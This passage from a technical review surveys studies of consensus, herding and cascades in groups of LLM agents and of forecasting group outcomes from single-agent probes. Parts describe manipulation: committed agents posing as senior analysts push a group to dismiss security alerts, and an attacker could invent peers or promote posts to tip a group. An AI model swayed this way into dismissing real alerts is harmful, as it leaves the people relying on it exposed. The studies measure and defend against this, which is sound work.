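De Marzo and colleagues tested this more systematically by varying *z* step by step, from 30 agents committed to one opinion to 30 committed to the other and back again. They recorded the values of *z* at which the majority opinion among the regular agents switched. The observed thresholds clustered around the predicted ones across all the models. For some opinion pairs, fewer than one committed agent per ten regular ones was enough to switch the majority.

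The procedure may have shifted the measured thresholds a little. After each change in *z*, the group had 50 steps to adjust before measurement began. If each step updates one agent, as in the main simulations, over a third of the 50 regular agents had not answered again by then. A group that is still adjusting will appear to change sides later than it would under slowly changing pressure, which would make the hysteresis look larger.

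An attacker may not need many agents, because regular agents respond to the opinions they see. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a small minority could have the same effect as a larger one by posting more often or by getting an algorithm to promote its posts. In a single conversation, a user could invent a list of peers.

### Group size and model capability

The 2026 study builds on *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which used a simpler formula. Agents in the 2024 study chose between two options with no reason to favour either, so the curve needed β but not *h*. Without bias, a group stays near an even split if β is below 1 and leans to one side if β is above 1.

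Full agreement requires a higher β. When everyone else supports A, an agent still chooses B with probability about *e*^(−2β), so a group of *N* has about *Ne*^(−2β) dissenters on average. This number falls below one when β exceeds (ln *N*)/2, the approximate threshold that the 2024 paper gives. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed fully in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't fit the curve, because it tended to go against small majorities. For most models, β fell as groups grew, until full agreement became practically impossible. The researchers estimated the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tried.

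The later study found almost the opposite. For three newer models in groups of 20 to 500, β stayed level or rose slightly with group size, while the bias shrank. Larger groups should then be at least as likely to get stuck on the disfavoured option. The two studies used different models and different kinds of options, so it is unclear which difference explains the reversal. In the 2024 study, De Marzo and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that the older models could not count long lists, because those models did about equally well on plain counting tasks at every length. Since the effect of group size differed between the studies, a researcher should probe a model with a list as long as the one its copies will see.

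### Debates and sampling temperature

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) uses the same equation, but with measurements from live groups. In a debate, every agent first answers alone, then sees the others' answers and updates its own over several rounds. Okawa recorded the balance in each round and estimated the strength of conformity and the bias from how the balance changed between rounds. In one task, agents chose between two neutral symbols, and in another, they assigned a job to Jane or John.

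In one case, Okawa went beyond fitting and predicted how mixed groups of three would behave, using parameters for GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 estimated from groups of three identical agents. The predictions agreed closely with the live mixed groups, which reached a weaker consensus than the identical ones. Averaging different response curves gives a flatter one, so a mixed group is less prone to tip. The test shows that measurements from one kind of group can predict how another kind behaves, but not that an offline probe would have given the same parameters.

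Okawa identifies sampling temperature as a main cause of biased consensus. In one experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built investment portfolios. In another, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged pairs of answers, one from each model. At temperatures below about 0.5, the groups soon concentrated on American stocks or on their own model's answers, and they performed worse. Mixing agents with different high temperatures reduced the bias and improved performance, though the investment returns covered only about five weeks.

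Low temperature can produce agreement without conformity, because it makes each copy more likely to choose the option they all already prefer. Okawa also observed the bias growing over successive rounds, which is better evidence that the agents influence one another. In the Jane and John task, the fitted conformity of the GPT models was negative, meaning they tended to move away from the majority. Any strong consensus among their copies more likely comes from a shared bias than from conformity.

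Okawa's equation divides both conformity and bias by the temperature, so the response curve should be five times steeper at temperature 0.1 than at 0.5. But the curves De Marzo and colleagues measured hardly differed between these temperatures, so rescaling a curve from one temperature to another is risky. Measuring the curve at the deployed agents' temperature avoids the problem.

### Herding in song recommendations

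In the experiments described so far, agents could revise their opinions. But often an agent acts only once, and its choice stays on record for later agents. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by adapting Music Lab, an experiment in which people could download unfamiliar songs and see how often others had downloaded each one.

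Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which ones to recommend. The researchers tested 13 models and gave each agent a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. For every model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In half of these groups the titles appeared in random order, and in the other half the most recommended songs came first.

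The independent agents' choices measure isolated preference, so the experiment directly tests how well that preference predicts the group's choices. The next table gives correlations for the groups that saw popular songs first. The first correlation compares each song's share of recommendations in these groups with its share among independent agents. The second compares its share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later ones. The capability score is a composite of benchmarks compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models.

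| | Reasoning model | Capability score | Correlation with independent choices | Correlation between first 30 and later agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 19 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 21 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| People in Music Lab | – | – | 0.56 | 0.72 |

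Independent choices predict most of the outcome for GPT-5 and almost nothing for Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma 3 4B groups, later agents reproduced the ranking of the first 30 agents nearly perfectly. Those first choices varied between groups, so different songs became popular in different groups. One could predict that a few songs will dominate in a Gemma 3 4B group, but not which ones.

Hashemi and colleagues also measured how far the distribution of recommendations differed from the independent one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On average, models without a reasoning stage diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models when titles appeared in random order, and 3.2 times as far when popular songs came first. The reasoning models were also more capable on average, so these averages don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of capability.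 DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, stayed much closer to its independent choices than DeepSeek-V3.1, which has a similar capability score. But Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning stayed closer than GPT-5 nano with reasoning.

De Marzo and colleagues measured the tanh curves with reasoning off or at its minimum. If reasoning weakens majority-following, deployed agents that reason may have a lower β than they measured, and fewer groups of those agents would have two stable states. Neither study ran the same model with and without reasoning, which would be the obvious next test.

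The studies also seem to disagree about whether more capable models conform more. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models in the same family tended to follow the majority more, although the effect was strong only for Qwen2.5. Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores moved less from their independent choices. A likely reason is that the tasks differ. An agent that receives two bare labels and a list of opinions has little besides the list to base its answer on, whereas an agent with lyrics can judge the songs for itself. If this explanation is right, a β measured with bare labels would not apply to agents that have evidence about the options.

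The models diverged from independent choices about nine times as far as the people in Music Lab did when songs appeared in random order, and about four times as far when popular songs came first. People also tended to correct early accidents. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices matched independent preferences better than earlier ones had, while the models showed no consistent improvement. Hashemi and colleagues treat this comparison as qualitative because the human study used different songs and people downloaded songs instead of recommending them. They also note that the models might have corrected themselves in a longer run.

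## Agents that see only their own contacts

De Marzo and colleagues could give every agent the same curve because every agent saw the whole group. On a social network, an agent sees only the accounts it follows, so two agents can face different situations. For example, one may see that 2 of its 10 contacts have shared a post, while another sees that 20 of its 100 have. If agents respond only to the fraction, which is a fifth in both cases, one curve works for all of them. If they also respond to the number of contacts, the researcher needs a separate curve for each number.

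Baumann and Starnini measured the response function *f*(*m*, *k*) of Mistral 7B, which is the probability that an agent shares a post when told in its prompt that *m* of its *k* contacts have shared it. With 2 sharers among 10 contacts, the probability was at most 0.01 for all four political posts they tried. With 20 sharers among 100 contacts, it was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

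### How a post spreads

In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that it is a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, and ask it to answer YES or NO to resharing the post. Besides the posts on limiting and on stopping migration, they used one on defunding the police and one on everybody's right to own a gun.

Baumann and Starnini used three kinds of network. Two are random, a sparse one where agents have two contacts on average and a denser one where they have five. In the third, each new agent links to three existing ones and tends to pick those that already have many links. Most agents there have three to five contacts, but a few hubs have dozens and occasionally more than a hundred.

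A cascade starts with randomly chosen agents, called seeds, sharing the post. In each round, the software queries every agent that has not shared and has gained a sharing contact. Agents can't undo a share, and the software queries an agent that declined again only if more of its contacts share. The cascade ends when a round adds no new sharers. For nearly every combination of post and network, the researchers ran 100 live cascades at each of 12 seed sizes. Their term "tipping seed" means the smallest fraction of seeds at which a cascade reaches half of the agents.

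### Repeated exposure

The response function covers a single decision, but an agent may decide several times. Suppose it shares with probability 0.1 when one contact has shared, and with probability 0.3 when a second one has. It declines both times with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the probability that it has shared by then is 0.37. In general, an agent with *m* sharing contacts has shared with probability

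$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\big(1-f(j,k)\big).$$

If two contacts share in the same round, the software still prompts the agent about each count in turn, so the order in which contacts share makes no difference. The formula also relies on the agent having no memory. An agent that remembered declining and always declined again would end up sharing with probability 0.1 in this example, not 0.37.

### From one agent to a cascade

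To calculate how far a post spreads, follow a link from an agent to one of its contacts, and let *q* be the probability that the contact shares without any influence from that agent. The contact may be a seed, which has probability ρ. Otherwise, it has to respond to its other *k* − 1 contacts, each of which shares with the same probability *q*. If everyone has *k* contacts,

$$q=\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m}q^m(1-q)^{k-1-m}F(m,k).$$

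The researcher starts with *q* = 0 on the right-hand side, puts the result back in, and repeats this until *q* stops changing. This gives the lowest fixed point, which is where a cascade that grows from its seeds stops. The same formula with all *k* contacts in place of *k* − 1 gives the final fraction of agents that have shared.

When agents have different numbers of contacts, the sum becomes an average over those numbers. An agent with 100 contacts counts 50 times as much in the equation for *q* as an agent with two, because 50 times as many links lead to it.

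Suppose that everyone has five contacts and responds as follows:

| Contacts that have shared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of sharing at this exposure, *f* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of having shared by now, *F* | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With 11% of agents as seeds, *q* settles at 0.30 and the post reaches 37% of the network, but with 12% it reaches almost everyone. The tipping seed is about 11.6%, where the low fixed point merges with the unstable one above it and both disappear.

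For the real posts, Baumann and Starnini put the measured responses into these equations and obtained the following tipping seeds:

| Post | Probability of sharing when 1 of 3 contacts has | Tipping seed, sparse network | Tipping seed, denser network | Tipping seed, network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | 0.02 | Above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
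| Defund the police | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The gun post is the only one that tips most easily on the sparse network. Agents there have so few contacts that a post must often spread through single exposures. On this network, each new sharer of the gun post sets off an average of 0.79 further agents through a single exposure, compared with at most 0.33 for the other posts. If this average were above one, even a tiny seed would spread widely.

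The differences between posts are smaller among agents with many contacts. An agent with 20 contacts becomes more likely than not to share once 28% to 34% of them have, or about six or seven contacts. With 152 contacts, the fraction falls to between 8% and 12%, but the number rises to between 12 and 18. Classic models of contagion assume either a fixed fraction or a fixed number, and neither assumption fits these results. Evidence about people is mixed. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype users in which the required fraction did not seem to depend on the number of contacts, and work on Twitter in which well-connected users were less likely to share any given message.

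### Forecasts that ignore the number of contacts

A researcher could save many queries by using one response curve for all agents. Baumann and Starnini tried several ways of getting such a curve. One was to average the measured responses, as functions of the fraction *m*/*k*, over all the numbers of contacts that occur in the network. Another was to use the response of an agent with 155 contacts, which imitates a measurement in one large group.

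The table gives each method's average error over the four posts and three networks. The error is the gap between the final share of sharers that the method predicts and the share predicted with the full *f*(*m*, *k*), averaged over seed sizes up to 30%. The averages for the large group are this report's own calculations from the twelve errors that Baumann and Starnini list.

| Response given to every agent | Average error, as a share of all agents |
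|---|---|
| Average in which each number of contacts counts once | 0.14 |
| Average weighted by how many agents have each number | 0.09 |
| Average weighted by how many links lead to those agents | 0.08 |
| Large group, matched by fraction of sharing contacts | 0.34 |
| Large group, matched by number of sharing contacts | 0.45 |

The large-group curve predicts too much spread if the researcher matches the fraction of contacts who have shared, and too little if the researcher matches the number. For an agent with three contacts, one sharer is a third of the total. In a group of 155, a third is far more than a member needs before sharing, so matching the fraction leads to a forecast in which the agent shares almost at once and every post takes over every network, even from the smallest seed. If the researcher matches the number, the agent responds as if 1 of 155 had shared, and the post hardly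 spreads beyond its seeds. These errors don't discredit the curve for groups in which everyone sees everyone.

The simple average works badly on the network with hubs because it gives too much weight to the few agents with many contacts. Only 11% of agents there have ten or more contacts, but they get 94% of the weight. For the post on limiting migration, the averaged agent becomes more likely than not to share at a fraction of about 0.20, while agents with three to five contacts need between 0.37 and 0.46. The forecast therefore predicts that a seed of at most 1% is enough for a takeover for every post, while the full response gives 4% to 13%. Weighting by agents or by links reduces the average error, but increases the error in three of the twelve combinations.

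In most cases the simple average makes typical agents too willing to share, so the forecast is too high. The exception is the gun post on the sparse network, where the forecast is too low. When a third of an agent's contacts have shared, the average gives a sharing probability of 0.45, but agents with three contacts share with probability 0.82. This explains why the forecast missed the cascade in the live group.

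Could the researcher keep the average and apply a correction? Baumann and Starnini show that, for small differences, the error in the final share is approximately

$$\Delta=\sum_{m,k}W(m,k)\,\big[F(m,k)-\bar F(m,k)\big],$$

where *F̄* is the repeated-exposure probability calculated from the averaged curve. The weight *W* is never negative, so the sign of the error depends on whether the average is too low or too high in the situations that carry the most weight. These are the situations that the cascade often produces, especially for agents with many contacts.

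The weight also grows near the tipping point. If one extra sharing link leads to *g* further links, these lead to *g*² more, and so on, the total including the first is 1/(1 − *g*). This is 2 when *g* is 0.5 and 10 when *g* is 0.9. A small error in the response can therefore change whether the forecast shows a takeover.

A simple correction would work only if the error were the product of one number for the network and one for the post. To test this, Baumann and Starnini calculated a single value for each post that measures how far the response to it departs from depending on the fraction alone. The four posts had nearly the same value, between 0.13 and 0.15, but on the same network the error divided by this value typically differed between posts by a factor of about two. The error depends on where the departures occur, and finding that out requires the measurements that the correction was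 supposed to replace.

Averaging adds no error if all agents have the same number of contacts. Baumann and Starnini started with a network in which every agent had seven contacts and gradually moved links to make the numbers more unequal. The error rose from zero to between 0.17 and 0.30, depending on the post. The large-group curve failed even on the equal network, because no agent there had 155 contacts.

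### How much the agreement proves

The forecasts that used the full response closely matched the live cascades, but they were unlikely to fail because the agents had no memory and the researchers had already measured the answers to every prompt that a live agent could receive. Baumann and Starnini call the agreement "expected" for this reason. The failure of the simpler curves is the stronger finding, because only measurement could have shown that the number of contacts mattered so much.

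The live runs still test whether the table is accurate enough and whether the queries behave the same way in a group. It is a little troubling that the post on defunding the police and, to a lesser extent, the one on limiting migration spread earlier than forecast. On both random networks, the live results for the police post were closer to the forecast from the simple average than to the one from the full response.

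Baumann and Starnini report this gap without explaining it. Sampling error in the table may be the cause. With 200 answers per entry, the value of 0.23 for the police post with one sharer among three contacts has a standard error of 0.03. Every simulated cascade draws from the same table, so running more simulations cannot remove such an error. On the sparse network, 72% of links lead to agents with two to four contacts. These agents can be in only nine situations with at least one sharer, so a few entries that are too low could delay the whole forecast. Measuring those nine again would take few queries. If the gap remained, the live queries must differ from the probes in some way, perhaps through the serving software.

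### Naming games on networks

Agents playing the naming game on a network also meet only their own contacts, but one at a time. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on networks. They reused the tables of memory states that Flint and colleagues had built for four models. They did not measure the models' responses again on the networks, and they state that they assume network structure does not affect those responses.

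The assumption is reasonable for this game. The prompt doesn't mention how many contacts the agent has, so that number can't directly affect the model's answer. An agent's position does affect which memories it accumulates, but the table covers all of them. The assumption would fail if the prompt named the partner or described the agent's place in the network. Passaro and colleagues ran no live agents on networks, so the only live checks of these tables come from groups in which any agent could meet any other.

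Network shape rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement, the same word usually won on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When its agents chose between "she" and "he", fully connected groups of 10,000 always settled on "she", but 95% of groups settled on "he" when each agent had only four contacts. Sparse networks also slowed agreement for most models, by up to a factor of 12 when QwQ-32B agents chose between "she" and "he".

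Large, fully connected groups of Llama 3.1 agents fail to agree when choosing between "young" and "old", but groups of 1,000 or more always agreed when each agent had four fixed contacts. Agreement disappeared again when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every encounter, which kept the number of contacts the same but gave each agent new partners. Lasting contacts were therefore necessary for agreement. Neighbours that keep meeting develop related memories, but a mean-field calculation treats their memories as independent, so it would miss this agreement even with a perfect table.

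The networks also changed how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. On a network of 10,000 agents with pronounced hubs, the median share needed was about 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they sat at random positions and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. A test in a fully connected group can't reveal this difference because all positions are equivalent.

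Even with random positions, a fully connected group was often harder to overturn than a network. Replacing the word that Phi-4 groups prefer took a median of 29% committed agents in fully connected groups and 13% where everyone had four contacts. Llama 3.1 groups needed 24% when fully connected but 31% with four contacts each, so a developer can't assume that a fully connected test will always overestimate, or always underestimate, the share needed in a network.

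### Memory and clusters

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) used live agents instead of a table. Sixteen copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash chose among ten letters on eight different networks. Every agent had three contacts and remembered its last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Four networks had short paths between all agents, and the other four had tight clusters or longer paths.

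The effect of memory depended on the network. The table shows how many encounters a group needed before the number of letters in use stopped changing much:

| Type of network | Memory of 2 | Memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Short paths | 419 | 615 |
| Clusters or longer paths | 926 | 190 |

In the clustered networks, agents with long memories quickly settled on the letter their neighbours used, but different clusters kept different letters. Pairs matched in about 89% of late encounters even though several letters survived. A developer who tracked only how often pairs matched could mistakenly conclude that the whole group shared one convention.

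Agents that linked different parts of a network matched their partners less often than others in the same network, while agents in dense neighbourhoods matched more often. The prompt described only past encounters, and agents that link different parts meet partners with conflicting habits, so the results don't show that the model responds differently in those positions. Because every agent had three contacts, the experiment can't show whether the number of contacts matters either.

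Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not make a forecast from a single copy, but they collected some of the data it would need. They sent 2,000 prompts without memory and found no significant preference among the letters. They also fitted a simple rule to the live choices, in which an agent picks the letter its recent partners used most, and the rule described those choices well. They then showed 240 histories from the runs to two other models offline. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 94%. The next step would be to run the fitted rule on the eight networks and see whether the reversal appears.

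### Responses taken from the group itself

The remaining two studies estimate the response from live groups. In De Nobili (2026), *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent sits on a square grid, sees whether its four neighbours are in state "yes" or "no", and answers which state it would like to have. As in the naming games of De Nobili and colleagues, the estimates come from logs of the runs. De Nobili fitted the log-odds of "yes" as

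$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=2(h+Jn),$$

where *n* is the number of neighbours in state "yes" minus the number in state "no", *J* measures the pull of each neighbour and *h* the model's own leaning. The leaning dominated in all three small models. At the lowest temperature, Llama 3.1 8B had *J* of about 0.35 and *h* of about 2.8. With all four neighbours on "no", the formula still gives a 94% chance of "yes".

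That figure is uncertain because such a neighbourhood rarely occurs in a group where nearly everyone is on "yes". An offline probe could present it as often as needed. Mistral 7B also kept a strong leaning at every temperature on the grid, but in the sharing experiment it almost never shared when few of its contacts had shared and almost always did when all of them had. How strongly a model follows its contacts therefore depends on the task and wording, and De Nobili's values describe agents with four neighbours answering that particular question.

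In *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), groups of 32 agents exchanged short arguments about mathematics problems or political statements over eight rounds. Each agent had its own background, and the prompt grouped incoming messages by whether they came from friendly or unfriendly contacts. In two of the four models, between 11% and 12% of groups weakened or overturned their initial majority, so counting first answers was not enough to forecast the result.

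El and colleagues fitted a formula to the opinion changes in these groups. It combines each agent's own leaning with a pull from its contacts. The formula predicted later opinions on new questions better than the standard alternatives did, using only the answers agents gave before seeing any messages. It also worked on types of network left out of the fitting. An offline probe could supply the agents' first answers, but the researchers estimated the strength of the pull by watching live groups.

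## Single-agent probes compared with trial runs of a group

El et al. and De Nobili estimated agents' responses from the same groups they wanted to explain. An offline probe would take less computation because it doesn't require running a group. It worked for Baumann and Starnini, whose prompts varied in only two numbers for each post. The alert task of Magistrali and Shani is harder to probe this way because each prompt contains up to five remembered encounters. They made forecasts from invented histories and from trial runs, so their study shows whether invented histories can replace trial runs.

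### The alert-triage experiment

In every round, software draws twelve random pairs from a group of twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Both agents in a pair handle the same alert at the same time, and each writes a one-sentence reason. Each agent remembers its own action, its partner's action and its partner's role from its last five encounters. The prompt rewards matching, so the pressure to agree comes from the instructions.

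A single agent dismissed the most suspicious of the six alerts with probability 0.012 and the most harmless with probability 0.893, and groups dismissed both at similar rates. The exceptions were the two borderline alerts, one with a missing log record and one with a late log record. Their dismissal probabilities differed by 0.043 for a single agent and by 0.28 for groups, and groups less often dismissed the one that the single agent dismissed more often. Groups of 24 dismissed alerts at nearly the same rates as groups of 12.

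Every run starts with 15 rounds in which all twelve agents are regular copies of the model. In most runs, software then replaces one to six of them, usually for 20 to 60 rounds, with committed agents that always dismiss the alert. In the main test, the committed agents appear as senior analysts and attach the same expert-sounding argument to every dismissal. Regular agents see one another's actions but not their reasons. The forecast target is the average probability that a regular agent dismisses the alert during the attack.

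### Invented histories and logged histories

For the first predictor, Magistrali and Shani simulated a group of twelve using a single agent's measured responses to invented histories. Some of these histories showed the partners' reasons.

For the alert with the late record, this forecast was about 0.72, which was 0.18 too high compared with the actual 0.54. The isolated preference of 0.345 was too low by about as much. The forecast from the invented histories was right that a group would dismiss more often than a lone agent, but it overestimated the difference so much that it was hardly more accurate than the isolated preference.

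Identical prompts should get the same answers in a probe as in a group, so the invented histories probably differed in some important way from those that live agents accumulate. In a live group, the same few agents keep meeting, so an agent's actions are connected to those of its partners. Magistrali and Shani don't identify which difference caused the error.

The second predictor uses the first 15 rounds of twelve group runs, before any committed agents had joined, as trial runs. For every decision by an agent with a full memory, the researchers recorded the dismissal probability and the number *d* of remembered partners who had dismissed. Averaging the probabilities for each *d* gives the response function *g*(*d*). These averages reflect the mix of histories that a live group produces, but they are based on few decisions for situations that rarely occur in the trial runs.

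### Following one forecast

Suppose that *k* of *N* agents are committed to dismissal and that regular agents dismiss with probability *m*. A regular agent's partner is one of the *N* − 1 others, so it dismisses with probability

$$\phi=\frac{k+(N-k-1)m}{N-1}.$$

Putting φ in place of *m* in the earlier mean-field formula gives the regular agents' next dismissal rate:

$$F(m;k)=\sum_{d=0}^{5}\binom{5}{d}\phi^d(1-\phi)^{5-d}g(d).$$

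The forecast is the fixed point, where *F*(*m*; *k*) = *m*. This calculation assumes that committed agents change how many dismissals the others see, but not how the others respond to a given number.

For the alert with the missing record, the response function given earlier leads to a dismissal rate of about 0.25 without committed agents. When six of the twelve agents become committed, the calculation proceeds as follows:

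| Step | Dismissal rate of regular agents | Probability that a remembered partner dismissed | Next dismissal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Fixed point | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The committed agents cause most of the first jump. The later, smaller increases come from regular agents who see one another dismiss more often.

In live groups, the rate reached 0.60 by the end of a 30-round attack, so the forecast was 0.12 too low. At the fixed point, about two thirds of memories contain four or five dismissals. The trial runs had produced only 97 decisions with four dismissals in memory and 11 with five, so the forecast relied heavily on the least certain entries. A researcher could measure those entries much more precisely with invented histories, as long as they resembled real ones.

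### Forecasts fixed before the runs

The method did much better on the alert with the late record. Magistrali and Shani chose the type of formula partly from earlier attacks by one, three and six committed agents, but they fitted the response only to rounds without an attack. They fixed their forecasts for two, four and five committed agents before running four groups for each number. They had decided in advance to count the method as successful if at least two of the three forecasts fell within 0.05 of the measured rates.

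| Committed agents among twelve | Measured rate | Forecast from trial runs | Straight line between earlier attacks | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.606 | 0.599 | 0.592 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.639 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.685 | 0.680 | 0.664 | 0.65 |
| Average error | – | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.029 |

All three forecasts were within 0.008, but a constant guess of 0.65 would also have met the tolerance, so meeting it is weak evidence. The comparison with other baselines is more convincing, because a researcher would not know to guess 0.65 without having seen an attack. A constant forecast equal to the average rate from the trial runs has an error of 0.11. The method also beat a straight line drawn between results from groups already under attack.

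The very small forecast errors are partly luck. The measured rates for four and five committed agents come from four groups each and have standard errors of about 0.013 and 0.017, which are larger than the forecast errors. Errors in the response and in the mix of memories also partly cancelled each other.

This calibration can take fairly little computation. When Magistrali and Shani later repeated the calculation using only three of the twelve trial runs, the average error was typically 0.013. Three runs of 15 rounds involve 1,080 decisions, fewer than the 1,400 queries needed to measure seven situations 200 times each.

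### New runs and larger groups

The researchers next forecast twelve averages for new groups of 12, 24 and 48 agents. Two were for control tests that repeated earlier conditions with fresh groups on the same server setup. All twelve forecasts were too high, but within 0.05 of the measured averages. Eight of the measured averages fell below their 95% prediction bands, including five of the six from groups of 24 or 48.

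Group size made little difference. With a third of the agents committed, the measured rate was 0.633 in groups of 12 and 24, and 0.626 in groups of 48. The serving software and hardware changed between the trial runs and the new runs, which may have contributed to the error, but refitting the response on the new system explained only about a quarter of the gap in attacked groups. The bands were also too narrow because live decisions were more correlated than the simulation allowed.

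When Magistrali and Shani replaced the six measured values of the response function *g* with a straight line, the average error on ten of these results fell from 0.022 to 0.010. On the three earlier forecasts, the line had been less accurate than the measured values. They made this comparison after seeing the results, so it doesn't establish which version would predict new results better.

The fitted curve has only one stable state, so the calculation predicts that a group will recover when committed agents leave. The same prediction doesn't follow for majority-following groups, which have two stable states. After attacks of 5 and 30 rounds, Magistrali and Shani replaced six committed agents with regular ones. The average dismissal rates returned to 0.529 and 0.531, within the predicted bands. Individual groups varied more, and only five of eight in each condition ended within 0.05 of their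 own earlier rate.

### Persuasive reasons

The response function takes the number of dismissals as input, but not the reasons given for them. For the alert with the missing record, the fixed-point calculation with three committed agents gives a dismissal rate of 0.34, an increase of about 0.09. The measured increase was 0.07 when the committed agents gave no reasons and 0.21 when they added their fixed argument.

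Letting regular agents see one another's reasons removed this increase but also raised the dismissal rate before the attack from 0.26 to 0.43. Forecasts based on counts failed in this condition too. On the alert with the late record, measured rates under attack were 0.41 to 0.52, below every forecast.

A control experiment replaced the displayed reasons with random words. Groups without committed agents dismissed the alert with the late record 62% of the time when they saw real reasons, 56% when reasons were hidden and 37% when they saw random words. Even meaningless text changed the result, so a probe should reproduce the text in an agent's memory as well as the actions.

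### An explicit rule

The single-agent probe gave a close forecast for the alert that a written policy forbade dismissing. Magistrali and Shani put six silent committed agents in a group of twelve. The dismissal rate forecast from invented histories was 0.012, and the measured rate was 0.011.

This was an easy case because the rate without an attack was also 0.011, so predicting no change would have been at least as accurate. When the committed agents gave their argument, the rate rose to 0.049. The forecast from trial runs was off by 0.039, within the tolerance of 0.05, even though violations of the rule had more than quadrupled. For rare but serious errors, the tolerance should be set relative to the usual error rate.

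Magistrali and Shani could not repeat the forecasts on Qwen2.5, Phi-4 or Gemma 3 4B because these models' answers were too close to 0 or 1, or depended too much on option order, for a group test. The comparison between invented histories and trial runs is therefore based on one small model and one kind of task.

### Better individual predictions, worse group forecasts

A trial run produces many individual decisions, so a researcher might choose the response function that predicts them best. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) tested whether that function also gives the best group forecast. Itkin reused 9,455 of the 32-agent discussions published by El and colleagues, and fitted formulas for the probability that an agent would agree with a statement, or give a certain answer to a mathematics problem, in the next round.

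Adding the opinions of an agent's contacts improved individual predictions in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test setting. It also improved group forecasts on average when the questions were new. When both the questions and the networks were new, the average gain in group forecasts was too uncertain to confirm.

The ranking reversed completely in one of the 16 combinations, in which groups of Llama 3.1 8B discussed political statements. The individual error in the table is log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. The group error is the average gap between forecast and observed opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1.

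| Information in the formula | Individual error | Group error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions and the round number | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Also the group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Also the opinions of the agent's contacts | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Itkin chose this example because it shows a clear reversal, so it doesn't indicate how common reversals are. One reason reversals can occur is that a group simulation feeds its own predictions into the next round. A small error that pushes every agent the same way can take the simulated group into situations that the live group never reaches. The formulas also left out information about questions and personas that El and colleagues had used, so these errors aren't evidence against their model.

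Itkin then fixed a test in advance on 24 new statements, using a Qwen and a Gemma model. The forecasts used the first three rounds of each live group to predict the next three. The simplest formula needed just two probabilities: *a*, that an agent who agrees will still agree in the next round, and *b*, that an agent who disagrees will change its mind. If a share *x* currently agrees, the next share is

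$$x'=ax+b(1-x).$$

With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.20, for example, the share settles at 0.80 wherever it starts. For Qwen, this formula had a typical error of about 0.12, compared with 0.38 for a more detailed formula that included contacts' opinions. For Gemma, neither formula was reliably better.

The detailed formula came from older statements, and Itkin adjusted only one of its numbers to the new group. The simple formula used only data from the group being forecast. For Qwen, three rounds on the group's own statement gave better forecasts than a detailed model of responses to other statements. This result doesn't mean that the agents ignored one another, because any influence among them had already affected the two measured probabilities.

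### Measuring influence by changing one opinion

A simple probe can test whether an agent responds to another's opinion. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) used opinions from 0 to 100, told an agent one neighbour's opinion, and fitted a straight line to the agent's updated answers as that opinion varied. The slope, called the coupling gain γ, is 0 if the agent ignores the neighbour and 1 if the agent's answer moves point for point with the neighbour's opinion.

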